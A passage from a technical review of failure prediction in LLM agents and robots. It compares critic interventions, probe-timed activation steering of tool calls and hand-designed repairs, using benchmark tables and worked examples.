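| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
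| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

No variant improved results on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax lost at least 25 percentage points on both. The largest gain was 2.8 points for Qwen in ALFWorld, where the agent nearly always failed.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with three quantities. Let p be the share of runs that fail without the critic, r the share of these that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

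p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, p was about 0.89, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56. The threshold is 0.56/0.68, or about 0.82, and the predicted gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. The researchers recommend such a pilot before anyone uses a critic. With so few successes among 50 tasks, though, the estimate of d is very rough.

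The formula is true by definition, but the paper's published rates do not always match its results. For MiniMax, the paper reports 61 rescued and 62 ruined runs across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would leave the success rate almost unchanged. The measured drop in success rates is therefore stronger evidence of harm than these counts.

Nearly all the harm came from interruptions at the very start of runs in which the agent already had the right answer. In one run, the question was which star of the sitcom "Roseanne" appears in "Scream 2". The agent already had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but after the critic intervened it began to search, received further warnings and ran out of steps without answering. The share of HotPotQA runs in which MiniMax gave no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

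The critic's high AUROC may also overstate its accuracy on individual runs, because the test data came from only 21 tasks and the critic may have learned which ones were hard. But better prediction would have had limited benefit. When the researchers kept the effects of rollback only for runs that had failed without it, success on HotPotQA rose by 4.0 to 7.7 points. Letting the agent finish two runs and always choosing the better one would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points, using about twice the compute.

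On HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded 51% of the time when the critic chose when to interrupt it, and 49% when it was interrupted equally often at random in the same test. Allowing interventions only after step 5 gave a success rate of 53%. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent at all, and a probe that triggered the same warnings could do the same damage.

### Changing the hidden states directly

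A system can also try to correct an agent by steering, which means adding a vector to the agent's internal activations instead of sending it a message. Steering works only if those activations influence what the agent does next, and a probe's accuracy does not establish that they do.

In the earlier worked example, the boots run had a hidden state of (1.8, −1.0) and a failure score of 0.88. Subtracting 0.85 from the first number lowers the score to just under 0.5. But the agent has already sent a search without the word "hiking", and the shop still returns rain boots. If later computation does not use the first number, the change affects only the probe's score. If the score reflects the difficulty of the task, lowering it does not make the task easier.

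Ke and colleagues found such a gap between detecting tool errors and correcting them. Changing the neurons with the largest weights in their probe affected the model's behaviour no more than control tests did. They then built separate steering directions. For each layer, they averaged what a selected group of neurons added to the hidden state on prompts the model handled correctly, and subtracted the average for prompts where it made the error.

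When no tool was available, adding this direction reduced the share of cases in which Qwen3-4B made a call from 53.4% to 11.4%. With a random direction built from the same number of neurons in each layer, the share was 58.0%. But steering every prompt also suppressed useful calls. Among prompts that required a tool, the share on which Qwen3-14B made a correct call fell from 76.7% to 58.1%.

Ke and colleagues used the probe to decide when to steer the model. They added one direction to the hidden states when the probe predicted an unnecessary tool call, another when it predicted a missing one, and nothing otherwise. Across six models, unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and correct calls on prompts that required a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. Half of that rise came from Gemma-3-4B, which improved from 7.8% to 50.8%.

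Control tests with Qwen3-4B separate the timing of the steering from its direction:

| Method | Unnecessary calls | Correct calls when a tool is required |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.1% | 75.6% |
| Real directions, shuffled timing | 24.3% | 71.1% |
| Random direction, timing from the probe | 5.6% | 80.0% |
| Real directions, timing from the probe | 3.4% | 91.1% |

Most of the reduction in unnecessary calls came from steering at the right time, since steering in a random direction also achieved it. The real directions mattered more for producing correct calls.

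Steering in either direction did not change how often the model wrote wrong argument values. For an error such as `months=5` in the loan example, the system can use the probe's warning to block the call or have the agent rewrite it, but steering has not been shown to correct the error.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tests more directly whether the signal a probe reads causes errors, in models that reason in text without tools. Its probes detected wrong reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95, and reached 0.79 at the first reasoning step, before any error appeared in the text. The researchers tried four interventions based on this signal, and none corrected the errors. They conclude that the signal is a symptom of the error and does not cause it.

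One intervention copied hidden states from correct solutions into wrong ones. Accuracy fell to 0% because the model's output became incoherent. This failure is weak evidence about whether the error signal causes the mistakes, because a whole hidden state contains much more than that signal, and replacing it can disrupt everything the model is doing. But the four failures together show that detecting an error early does not provide an easy way to fix it.

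### Matching the repair to the failure

A repair is more likely to work if it supplies what the agent is missing. In the boots run, the system could tell the agent that its search left out "hiking". A single failure score does not identify the missing word, so the system would need a second model to read the text, or a probe that predicts the type of failure.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* takes the latter approach with robots. Its probe raises an alarm when it predicts a failure, then predicts which of ten types the failure will be, such as a failed grasp or a misplaced object. The researchers chose the alarm threshold to limit both false alarms and failures detected too late. In 4 to 7 of 14 tests, depending on the limits chosen, the method gave no threshold because the data could not support both limits.

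In one simulated task, the robot had to put a bowl in the left compartment of a dish drainer but was about to drop it in the right one. The alarm paused the robot, the system moved the gripper left, and the robot completed the task. In a test with a real robot, the gripper was about to miss a mushroom, and the system steered it towards the mushroom before letting it continue. The researchers designed these repairs by hand for each type of failure and present them only as demonstrations. They did not measure how often the repairs work or how often they disrupt a run that would have succeeded.
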